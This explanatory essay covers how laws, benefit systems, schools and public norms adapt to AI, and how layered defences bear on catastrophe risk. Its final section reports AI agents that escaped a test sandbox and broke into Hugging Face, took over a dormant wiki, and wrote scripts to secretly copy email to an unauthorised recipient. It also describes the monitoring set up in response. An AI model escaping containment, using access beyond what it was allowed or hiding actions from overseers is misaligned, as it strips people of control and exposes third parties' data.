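The United States has no general AI law, but its states have passed many narrower ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has passed a law on audits.

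Federal policy has relied on a voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors. Companies can agree to such an accord quickly because nobody can enforce it.

The administration has also tried to restrain the states. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Two months later the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then unseated a state senator, and he plans to reintroduce it.

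*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy". New York and Illinois could produce useful evidence. An audit can show that a company is ignoring its safety plan before anything goes wrong, while an incident report arrives only afterwards. If both states published what they found, Congress could see whether audits or incident reports uncover more problems. But 131 new laws in a year will only work as an experiment if somebody compares the results and legislators repeal the laws that fail.

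States can also change their laws before learning anything from them. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The replacement relies mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the new law drops many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

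Opponents of separate state AI laws argue that 50 sets of rules fragment the market. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, says that some laws require companies to verify users' ages while others limit collection of the personal data needed to do it. Small firms may leave some states as a result. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster firms would adopt AI.

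Fragmentation is a serious concern for a small company that sells hiring software in 30 states. It is a weaker objection to laws such as the Utah bill, which applied only to developers training extremely large models. The bill placed its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, which can afford lawyers in every state.

Congress has moved towards letting stricter state laws stand. A House draft in June would have blocked state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI." The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws.

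A federal minimum of this kind would let states keep experimenting, but courts might struggle to decide which state laws are weaker than the federal one. If the federal law required audits as well as incident reports within 15 days, a state law with a 72-hour reporting deadline and no audits would be stricter on reporting but weaker on audits. Trahan hasn't yet published the full text. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may still move faster than Congress.

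### What happened when Congress moved fast

In the week ending 21 March 2020, 3.3 million Americans filed new unemployment claims, more than ten times as many as the week before. On 27 March President Trump signed the CARES Act, which added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and extended them to self-employed people. It also gave most adults a one-off payment of $1,200. The federal tax agency already had bank details for many of them, and the first payments arrived about two weeks later.

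Unemployment benefits were harder to pay because each state runs its own system. Many of the states' old computers could add the same sum to every claim but couldn't easily calculate a share of each person's former wage, which is largely why Congress chose a flat $600 a week. A payroll clerk who had earned $700 a week and qualified for a $350 state benefit would have received $950. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated that about three-quarters of eligible workers could get more in benefits than they had earned.

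Speed also made fraud easier. Self-employed people could at first claim benefits without proving their earnings. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, later estimated that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11% to 15% of the total.

Even so, the money helped reduce poverty. Under the Census Bureau's broader measure, which counts government aid, the poverty rate fell from 11.8% in 2019 to 9.1% in 2020, despite the largest job losses since the Great Depression.

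Britain avoided some of the American delays by paying through employers. The government announced its furlough scheme on 20 March 2020 and opened it for claims a month later. Firms claimed up to 80% of the wages of staff they had sent home, and on the first day they applied on behalf of more than a million people. The tax authority could check the claims because employers already reported each worker's pay every payday. The scheme initially missed some people who had just changed jobs, because they weren't yet in those records.

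The pandemic was in some ways an easy test. Everyone could see the emergency, few people blamed the unemployed, and politicians expected the crisis to end. Job losses from AI might build up over several years while economists argued about the cause. Governments could still prepare for these losses in the same way, by building payment systems and records in advance.

### Trials, expiry dates and automatic triggers

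Legislators can build some flexibility into the law. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision while some of the usual rules or penalties don't apply. Sandboxes are one response to the Collingridge dilemma, because the regulator learns about a product before it spreads.

The best-known example is the sandbox that Britain's financial regulator opened in 2016. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms raised about 15% more capital after joining than comparable firms did. This finding doesn't show that the regulator wrote better rules or that customers were safer.

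The AI Act requires every member state to run an AI sandbox. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports that the deadline has moved back a year, to August 2027. The EU will also be able to run its own sandbox, with priority for smaller companies. Raposo doubts that many companies will volunteer. Those that follow the agreed plan in good faith avoid fines, but they remain liable for any harm and get little else in return. The companies a regulator most needs to watch may also be the least likely to apply.

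A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. This is meant to make them review the evidence, but they don't always do so. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance powers an expiry date, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. Congress also let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse despite good evidence that it had raised workers' earnings. An expiry date is more useful if the same law pays for an evaluation that finishes before the vote.

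The extra $600 a week in unemployment benefits also had a fixed end date. It ended in late July 2020, when unemployment was still above 10%, and Congress didn't agree on a smaller supplement until December. A preset trigger would have tied the payments to the unemployment rate instead.

The United States has had a trigger of this kind since 1970. Its Extended Benefits programme pays for extra weeks of support in states with high and rising unemployment. Under one version of the rule, a state's unemployment rate must average at least 6.5% over three months and be at least 10% higher than in the same months of one of the previous two years.

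Suppose AI raises a state's unemployment rate from 5% to 8%, and it stays there for three years. Extra weeks of unemployment benefits are available for the first two years because the rate is well above the earlier 5%. They stop in the third year, although just as many people are out of work, because the rate was also 8% in both previous years. Congress had to temporarily relax this comparison with earlier years after the 2008 financial crisis for the same reason. The rule suits a recession much better than a lasting fall in demand for office workers.

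A trigger can also go off too soon. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending people money automatically when the national unemployment rate, averaged over three months, rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. Unemployment crossed that threshold in the summer of 2024 without a recession. Some unnecessary payments may be acceptable if they let help arrive quickly. With AI, a harder problem is that an unemployment trigger could miss young people who give up looking for work, so a government might also need to track how many school-leavers and graduates find jobs.

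Regulation can also use triggers. The Commission originally wanted the AI Act's high-risk duties to start a fixed time after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead, which give companies certainty and stop the Commission from controlling the start date. But the EU could face the same problem again in 2027 if the standards are still missing. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

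### Whether AI speeds up government

AI might help governments keep up with the changes it causes by saving officials time. In late 2024, the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, for three months. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, but people are poor judges of how long a task would otherwise have taken.

Britain's trade department ran a smaller trial and also observed staff at work. Copilot users wrote summaries faster and better than other staff, but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. Similarly, programmers wrote far more code without releasing much more software.

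AI has done better on large, repetitive tasks. A tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a public review of the water industry into themes. This took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Doing this by hand could have taken officials months.

But reading and drafting are a small part of lawmaking. If they took three of the 38 months between the AI Act's proposal and its adoption, and AI made them ten times as fast, the Act would still have taken more than 35 months. Most of the remaining time went to negotiation, which people may not want to shorten much. Six countries had still named no authority by June 2026. They had to decide which agency would get the powers and the money, and slow drafting was not the main reason for the delay.

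Automation can also help an agency make mistakes faster. From 2015 Australia's welfare agency compared benefit claims with tax records and assumed that people had earned the same amount every fortnight. Under this scheme, known as Robodebt, the agency demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic rather than AI. Officials kept using it despite warnings that it was unlawful, and a more capable system wouldn't have prevented that.

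AI therefore seems most likely to help agencies that already work well and have a backlog of routine cases. For example, it could check benefit claims for errors during the next surge, if the agency has enough staff to handle appeals.

### Signs that institutions are keeping up

One measure of how quickly laws and institutions adapt is the time between the first clear evidence of a harm and the first case in which an authority stops it. This is a better measure than the number of new laws, since a country can pass laws without enforcing them. The EU took about two years to ban nudification apps. If authorities remove such apps from the market during 2027, the ban will have worked reasonably quickly.

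December 2027 will be a harder test, because by then all 27 EU member states should have authorities with enough staff to inspect hiring software. A second postponement would suggest that the EU can't carry out its own rules, whatever their merits.

New York could publish how many incidents developers report under the RAISE Act and how it responds. It would be a good sign if other states copied the parts of the law that worked, and a better sign if New York repealed a part that failed.

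Governments can test their benefit systems before mass job losses occur. A state could run a drill with ten times the usual number of claims, all simulated and some made to look fraudulent, and measure how many of the legitimate ones it would pay correctly within three weeks. If the computers failed, officials would have time to replace them before laid-off workers needed the money.

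## How schools, norms and public attitudes adjust

A government can order schools to adopt a policy on AI, but teachers and pupils largely settle what counts as cheating. Such customs tend to change later than the tools that disrupt them. The sociologist William Ogburn named this delay "cultural lag" in 1922. His main example was industrial accidents. Machines were already injuring many American workers in the 1870s, but an injured worker usually had to sue his employer for compensation. States began passing laws that made compensation nearly automatic only around 1910.

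Ogburn allowed that people could adapt in advance, and that education or art could change while technology stood still. LibreTexts' *Ogburn's Theory* nonetheless associates his idea of cultural lag with technological determinism, the belief that technology drives all other social change. A better objection is that calling customs "lagging" assumes we know where they ought to end up. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, criticises this assumption of progress, and *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* argues that the term let social scientists take sides while seeming impartial. A teacher who bans chatbots and one who sets homework that uses them can each accuse the other of lagging. To settle the dispute, they would need to know how AI affects learning.

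### From bans to new kinds of assessment

New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, weeks after its release, and lifted the ban in May. That July, Britain's Russell Group of 24 leading universities agreed to teach students and staff how to use AI appropriately. Institutions have since focused on rules for acceptable use, disclosure and detection, according to *Verified, not generated* (2026).

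OpenAI withdrew its AI-text detector in 2023 because it was inaccurate, and Stanford researchers found that several others wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written. The best detectors are now much more accurate, but they still can't show whether a student understood the essay.

Some universities have changed how they assess students. Since 2025 the University of Sydney has been moving to a mix of supervised assessments, where teachers control the use of AI, and open assessments, where students may use it. Some governments have also made AI a school subject. China requires at least eight hours of AI lessons a year, according to To Vima.

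### Whether AI helps students learn

Good evidence arrived after most of these decisions. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay by a critic of AI in schools, cites a Stanford review of more than 800 studies of AI in education, only 20 of which could show cause and effect. The results of three of the most informative studies seem to conflict.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned Turkish high-school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with an AI tutor that offered hints instead of answers, or without AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 American undergraduates spend up to 35 minutes learning about a technical topic and writing an essay on it, with or without AI. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 pupils in one Chinese county over 30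 months as most of them took up AI.

| | Work done with AI | Later tests without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey, ordinary chatbot | Practice scores 48% higher | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Turkey, tutor giving hints | Practice scores 127% higher | No clear difference |
| United States, any AI tool | Essay quality 8% higher | Scores 13% higher at once, 8% higher a week later |
| China, pupils' own choice | Homework scores 18% higher | Monthly exam scores 20% lower within six months |

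The American gain after a week could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Some students also broke the rules on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain about a fifth of the immediate gain.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how students used the time AI saved them. The American students worked for a fixed period in a supervised room, and most used AI to explain things. The few who had it write for them handed in much better essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. The Chinese pupils worked at home, and their average time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45. About 80% of the AI users finished so fast, and with such high marks, that they were probably copying answers. The AI users who spent as long on assignments as non-users got about the same exam results as them.

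How students use AI therefore seems to matter more than whether they use it. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly assigned some students to be steered towards better ways of using the same tool, for example by withholding answers. In four of the six, this raised later test scores.

The Chinese figures need some caution because the study did not randomly assign pupils to use AI. Strömberg and colleagues assume that, without AI, users' marks would have followed the same path as those of pupils who never used it. But a pupil who was losing interest in school might start using AI for that reason, and his marks would have fallen anyway. The reported loss is also very large, at 1.4 standard deviations. The more usual measure, within single subjects, gives about half that, which is still around seven times the typical effect in education research.

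Other data do suggest that copying is common. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a working paper, not yet peer reviewed, in which pupils' behaviour changed only on problems that are easy to hand to AI. The change grew over nearly three years and disappeared when pupils were supervised.

Moving marks from homework to supervised exams may not be enough to stop pupils copying from AI. A closed-book exam already decided which university the Chinese pupils could attend, and most AI users among them still seem to have copied their homework. One reason, *The 50 Percent Problem* suggests, is that pupils who would rather do the work themselves feel like fools when classmates get better marks for less effort. A teacher could remove that pressure by not grading homework, or by having pupils do the important exercises in class.

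Among pupils who had used AI for five months, the estimated loss fell from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025, which is a sign of adjustment. If it kept falling at that rate, it would disappear in late 2029. A child who started secondary school in 2023 would leave before then, so the school system could adapt too late to help that child.

### Learning to doubt recordings

*Always Account for Adaptation*, a Substack essay, argues that forecasters tend to imagine a new technology arriving in a society that doesn't adapt to it. Its author recalls stocking up on beans in Helsinki in early 2020, sure that nobody else would react to COVID-19, only to find the shelf empty a week later. The essay predicts that people will likewise stop trusting pictures and videos from unknown sources, so fakes will fool fewer people than alarmists expect.

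This kind of adjustment has drawbacks, as the essay acknowledges. A bystander's phone video of police violence loses much of its value if viewers trust only established news organisations. General doubt also helps the guilty, an effect the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend". Once everybody knows that fakes exist, a minister taped taking a bribe can say the tape is fake.

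Suppose people used to believe 90% of real recordings and 60% of fake ones, but after several scandals they believe 50% of real ones and 20% of fake ones. Fakes now fool them a third as often, but the gap between the two rates is still 30 percentage points, so they are no better at telling real from fake. They are also far more likely to believe a minister who dismisses a real recording as fake.

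Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues tested whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing a scandal as misinformation, in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Doing so won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. The video result is reassuring, although the experiments took place before convincing fake video was easy to make.

### Whether people will learn to resist AI's arguments

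The essay extends its claim to persuasion. If AI can argue convincingly for anything, a convincing argument is no longer a reason to believe its conclusion, and people will also hear the opposing argument from someone else's AI.

The best evidence so far is less comforting and comes from about 19,000 text conversations in which researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford compared AI models with human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI moved people's views on British policy issues 4.6 points further, on a 100-point scale, than elite debaters did. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In another trial, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21p and professional fundraisers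 raised it by 7p.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote, almost 300 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

These trials do not directly test the essay's prediction, because nobody told participants whether they were talking to a machine, and no rival AI argued back. But telling people may not help much. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), nearly 95% of participants believed the label on a message, but it did not significantly affect how much the message persuaded them. An earlier research review, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), found mixed results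 on labels.

Time reduced the AI's influence more. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was undetectable. One conversation evidently does little lasting harm, but many people talk to chatbots every day, and nobody has yet measured the effects of repeated persuasion.

The essay's case is therefore stronger for pictures than for arguments. It also says that adaptation could fail if a capability is secret, concentrated in few hands and sudden. A reader objected in the comments that many people don't know what current models can do, which means that even a publicly sold capability can be secret to them.

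### What people lose besides their wages

A payroll clerk who loses her job can be miserable even if a generous benefit covers her rent. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed. They found that the unemployed villagers read less and took less part in village life than before, despite having unlimited free time. Jahoda later argued that, besides income, a job gives people a daily structure, regular contact with others, a shared purpose and a place in society.

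Later researchers separated these losses from the loss of pay. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed German men through the 1980s and found that unemployment reduced their satisfaction with life far more than the lost income could explain. In a refugee camp in Bangladesh, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly gave some people paid work and others a similar amount of money without work. The work improved mental health much more than money alone, and two-thirds of the workers said they would keep working for a time without pay.

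Some of the harm of unemployment depends on norms, which can change. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues found that long-term unemployed Germans became noticeably happier when they officially retired, though they were out of work before and after. They were no longer failing to do what others expected of them. The economist Andrew Clark found that unemployment hurt British people less when more people around them were also out of work.

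If AI displaced most clerks, a 58-year-old former clerk might come to feel retired. A 23-year-old who has never had a job is less likely to feel that way, and feeling retired would not give either of them the structure and company that Jahoda described. The refugee study suggests that organised, useful activity would improve their well-being more than a higher benefit would, provided the benefit already covers their needs.

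### What public opposition achieves

People in most countries are wary of AI. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use, and 16% were more excited than concerned. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. The share in South Korea was 16%.

Some officials see this worry as an obstacle. MeriTalk reports that Keith Sonderling, the US deputy labour secretary, argued at a conference that fearful headlines discourage adoption, and that workers would worry less about losing their jobs if they understood the basics of AI. Training may well help people use AI, but it may not produce the enthusiasm he expects. A payroll clerk can fear the software because she understands it, and Stephanie Tully and colleagues found in 2025 that people who knew less about AI were generally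 keener to use it.

*The 50 Percent Problem* notes that by mid-2026 opposition to AI was growing in the United States, most visibly to data centres. According to Data Center Watch, a research project, local opponents helped to block or delay $64 billion worth of American data-centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025. A council that refuses a site can protect residents' water and electricity bills, but that doesn't protect clerks' jobs from AI, because their employer can use a data centre elsewhere.

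Opponents win protection more reliably when they demand something specific from somebody who needs them. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. Similarly, employers came to support the compensation laws that Ogburn studied, partly because injured workers had begun to win more lawsuits.

Resistance can also slow useful adjustment. While New York's schools blocked ChatGPT, their teachers had less chance to learn how pupils would use it. But the ban delayed them by only four months, and pupils who copied their homework for two years may have lost much more. A temporary refusal seems worthwhile if somebody uses the time to find out what the tool does.

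### China's rules on human-like AI

In China, the state is setting some of these norms. On 10 April 2026, five government bodies published rules for AI services that imitate human personality and emotion, such as artificial companions, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the risks that were growing before the rules.

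Companies must give users a convenient way to leave a conversation, and must promptly identify and respond to security risks that users face, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. The rules took effect on 15 July, less than seven months after the government published a draft.

That is fast, and it may protect some vulnerable people before dependence on AI companions becomes normal. But the government also wants to control what the companions say. The stated aims include national security, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) reports that the draft barred gambling, obscenity and content that endangered national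 security.

Rules can make it easy to leave a conversation with an AI, but a lonely user may not want to. To learn whether the norm has taken hold, researchers would need to measure how many heavy users cut back and whether those users then spent more time with other people.

### Telling adjustment from resignation

If surveys in 2030 show far less worry about AI, people may have found ways to live well with it or may have given up objecting. Asking whether they are satisfied won't show which, because AI may by then have shaped what they want.

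Pollsters could also ask whether people think objecting would change anything. About six in ten Americans told Pew in 2025 that they wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. A fall in worry would be adjustment if it happened because more people felt they had that control, and those who opted out or complained got results, but it would be resignation if more people said there was nothing they could do.

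Behaviour would provide stronger evidence. Schools could give pupils a yearly test without AI and see whether scores recover. Researchers could show people a mix of real and fake recordings each year and compare how many of each they believe. If belief in both fell equally, people would have become more suspicious without getting better at telling them apart.

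## Whether adaptability lowers the risk of catastrophe

Adaptability lowers the risk of catastrophe only if people act before a disaster or while they can still contain it. New York's schools could drop their ban on ChatGPT after four months without much harm, but a health ministry that misjudges an engineered epidemic may not get a chance to correct its mistake. Societies have often adjusted to new technologies only after many people had been hurt.

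### Three layers of defence

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) divide humanity's defences into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, and response keeps it from becoming global. Resilience, a word they use more narrowly than most writers on AI, is humanity's ability to survive a global catastrophe and recover. An engineered epidemic must get past all three layers to cause extinction. Somebody must release the pathogen, health authorities must fail to contain it, and it must either reach even people on remote islands and submarines or leave too few survivors to rebuild.

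The risk of extinction is the product of three probabilities: that prevention fails, that response fails once prevention has failed, and that resilience fails once both have failed. If these are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 over a century, the risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1%, and halving any one of them halves the risk to 0.5%. The chance that prevention and response both fail, resulting in a global catastrophe, is 5%, but humanity would usually survive one.

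Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which probability is easiest to halve. Cutting the chance that response fails from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the total risk by a fifth. Cutting the chance that prevention fails from 0.1 to 0.05 is a smaller change, but it halves the total risk. Response can do almost nothing against a large asteroid, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food. Where every layer can help, a large budget should cover all three, because the cheapest improvements to each soon run out.

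Adaptation to AI mostly strengthens the first two layers. Screening DNA orders helps with prevention, and disease surveillance helps with response. Resilience is harder to plan for. *No Place to Hide?* (2026) compares how well places would withstand seven kinds of threat, including nuclear war, pandemics and large cyberattacks, and finds that nowhere is safe from all of them. Australia does well against the widest range of threats, but it would still need trade and international cooperation.

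### When one failure weakens every layer

The multiplication is reassuring, because three mediocre defences bring the risk down to 1%. But an analyst who estimates each layer separately can get a total that is far too low if one cause, such as a breakdown of government, weakens all of them at once. In this invented example, each layer fails as often on average as before:

| | Government works (80% chance) | Government breaks down (20% chance) | Average |
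|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention fails | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Response fails | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Resilience fails | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Risk of extinction | 0.2% | 16.2% | 3.4% |

The risk is 3.4% instead of 1%, and nearly all of it comes from the cases in which government breaks down. The formula is still correct, but the later probabilities have to be conditional on the earlier failure. When prevention fails in this example, the chance that the government has broken down rises from 20% to 60%, so the response is likely to fail too.

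This changes which measures are worth paying for. Making the response twice as reliable while government works would lower the total only to 3.3%, whereas halving the chance of a breakdown would lower it to 1.8%. A country could buy excellent disease surveillance and still be in danger because nobody would act on the results in a crisis.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out interactions between layers of defence. They do discuss "risk factors", such as regional wars and poor global governance, that weaken many defences without threatening extinction themselves. They also cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway after a terrorist attack at another airport. Planes diverted by the attack had blocked the taxiways, so other aircraft had to taxi on the runway.

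COVID-19 provides some evidence that shared foundations matter more than specialised preparation. In a 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators found that pandemic preparedness scores did not predict infection rates, but countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. One of those scores was the Global Health Security Index, which Gandhi and colleagues used to assess Australia. The comparison can't prove that trust prevented infections, since trusting countries differ from others in many ways.

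### From lost jobs to catastrophe

AI could damage these foundations through the labour market. Stephanie Bell and the economist Anton Korinek argued in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2023 that AI could endanger democracy by increasing inequality. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred describe three ways in which sudden mass unemployment could make a catastrophe more likely. The evidence for these three varies a lot.

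If AI puts skilled people out of work, more of them might become willing to use it to do harm. Sterri and Skjelbred cite a study of Palestinian suicide attackers by Efraim Benmelech and colleagues, which found that when unemployment was high, armed groups recruited better-educated attackers, who struck more important targets. But those groups were already fighting a conflict, so the study is weak evidence on whether skilled workers elsewhere would turn to terrorism if they lost their jobs.

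**Authoritarian politics.** Angry voters might choose leaders who refuse to cooperate with other countries on AI. The claim about voters is better supported than the claim about cooperation. Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that Western European regions more exposed to Chinese imports moved towards nationalist and radical-right parties. Manuel Funke and colleagues studied 20 countries from 1870 to 2014 and found that far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average after financial crises. They found no similar pattern after ordinary recessions, however, and nobody knows whether job losses from AI would affect politics more like a financial crisis or a recession. The leaders these voters chose might also still cooperate on AI, because hostile governments can work together against a specific danger, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they both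 supported the eradication of smallpox during the Cold War.

Unstable countries might be more likely to fight, which would increase the risk of nuclear war or engineered epidemics. Sterri and Skjelbred cite a study by Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello for this, but it mainly shows the reverse: international tension is followed by lower investment and employment. The Soviet collapse is a closer parallel, because it left nuclear material poorly guarded and weapons scientists short of pay. The United States then paid to secure the weapons and give the scientists civilian work. No catastrophe followed, though it's hard to know how much of that was due to the programme.

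Job loss plausibly leads to political anger, but the evidence gets weaker with each further step towards catastrophe. The case for wage insurance or retraining therefore has to rest mainly on how much they help workers.

Sterri and Skjelbred think rapid job losses could unite workers across borders behind a ban on advanced AI research, which might prevent a catastrophe. Income support could weaken that movement by making job loss bearable, so they suggest supporters of a ban might want faster automation in the short run. They accept that this is ethically dubious and that too much disruption could lead to chaos or authoritarian rule.

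In the invented example, if this gamble raised the chance of a breakdown from 20% to 30%, the risk of extinction would rise from 3.4% to 5%. The resulting ban would have to remove about a third of that risk just to offset the unrest. Workers might also settle for less than a ban, as Hollywood's screenwriters did when they won limits on how studios use AI.

### Failures that leave no chance to learn

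The main objection to relying on adaptability is that societies usually learn from failures, and some failures leave no chance to learn. How much this matters depends on how many survivable accidents come first. If one serious AI accident in 20 would be catastrophic, there is an 86% chance that the first three will be survivable, compared with 12.5% if one in two would be.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless the world leaves its present condition. In that condition, states have limited ability to stop individuals from doing harm, countries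 have limited ability to act together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction if they could.

In one of Bostrom's thought experiments, anyone can make a nuclear weapon from common materials. A government could ban research in nuclear physics, or even try to remove all glass, metal and sources of electricity, but cities might be destroyed before it succeeded. One possible real threat he mentions is biological tools that would let anyone with basic training kill millions.

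Insurance and better-trained staff would not be enough against such an invention. Bostrom thinks stabilising a vulnerable world would take far stronger preventive policing and global governance. Building these would also be adaptation, but a society would need them before the invention spread. Its citizens would have to accept a level of surveillance that a tyrant could abuse.

The economist Robin Hanson notes in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018) that Bostrom does not mainly argue that his hypothesis is true. Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Another reply to Bostrom, in line with Toner's case for building defences early, is that preparation partly determines which inventions are fatal. This reply applies to threats people can foresee, but not to an invention that surprises everyone.

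The philosopher Herman Cappelen and his colleagues worry about preventing too many small accidents, because people may need to see accidents before they will support a ban on dangerous research. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that companies can dismiss a small accident as a fault they can fix, while a very large one may come too late. There may also be no warning if an AI system behaves well until it is so powerful that it no longer has to.

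### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", so the aftermath shows how well people learn from a near miss.

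The company had missed earlier signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says an internal team saw agents reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not realise how significant the agents' behaviour was, and testing resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first sign, connected it to the intrusion the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, Mowshowitz gives the company some credit for announcing this quickly but calls the lack of human monitoring a colossal failure.

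OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, after checking its findings with the security company CrowdStrike. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, published their own the same day. The computer scientist David Duvenaud says OpenAI gave outside investigators only limited access to its systems, according to Denar's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*.

OpenAI also paused part of the training of its newest models and moved staff to security and safety. It now requires software to monitor the reasoning that its most capable models write down as they use tools in training and tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may overstate how well the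 monitoring works, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve it.

OpenAI changed how it reports AI safety incidents after outsiders exposed a gap in its disclosures. In September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials had known and chosen not to disclose it, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI then let any employee flag a case for disclosure. It promised to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*.

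In October the company disclosed four more cases, including two it rated "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed for months (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In November it described an agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, this had happened only a few weeks earlier, so the new controls had not ended such behaviour. The number of reports can't show whether misbehaviour became more common, because some cases were old and better reporting reveals more of them.

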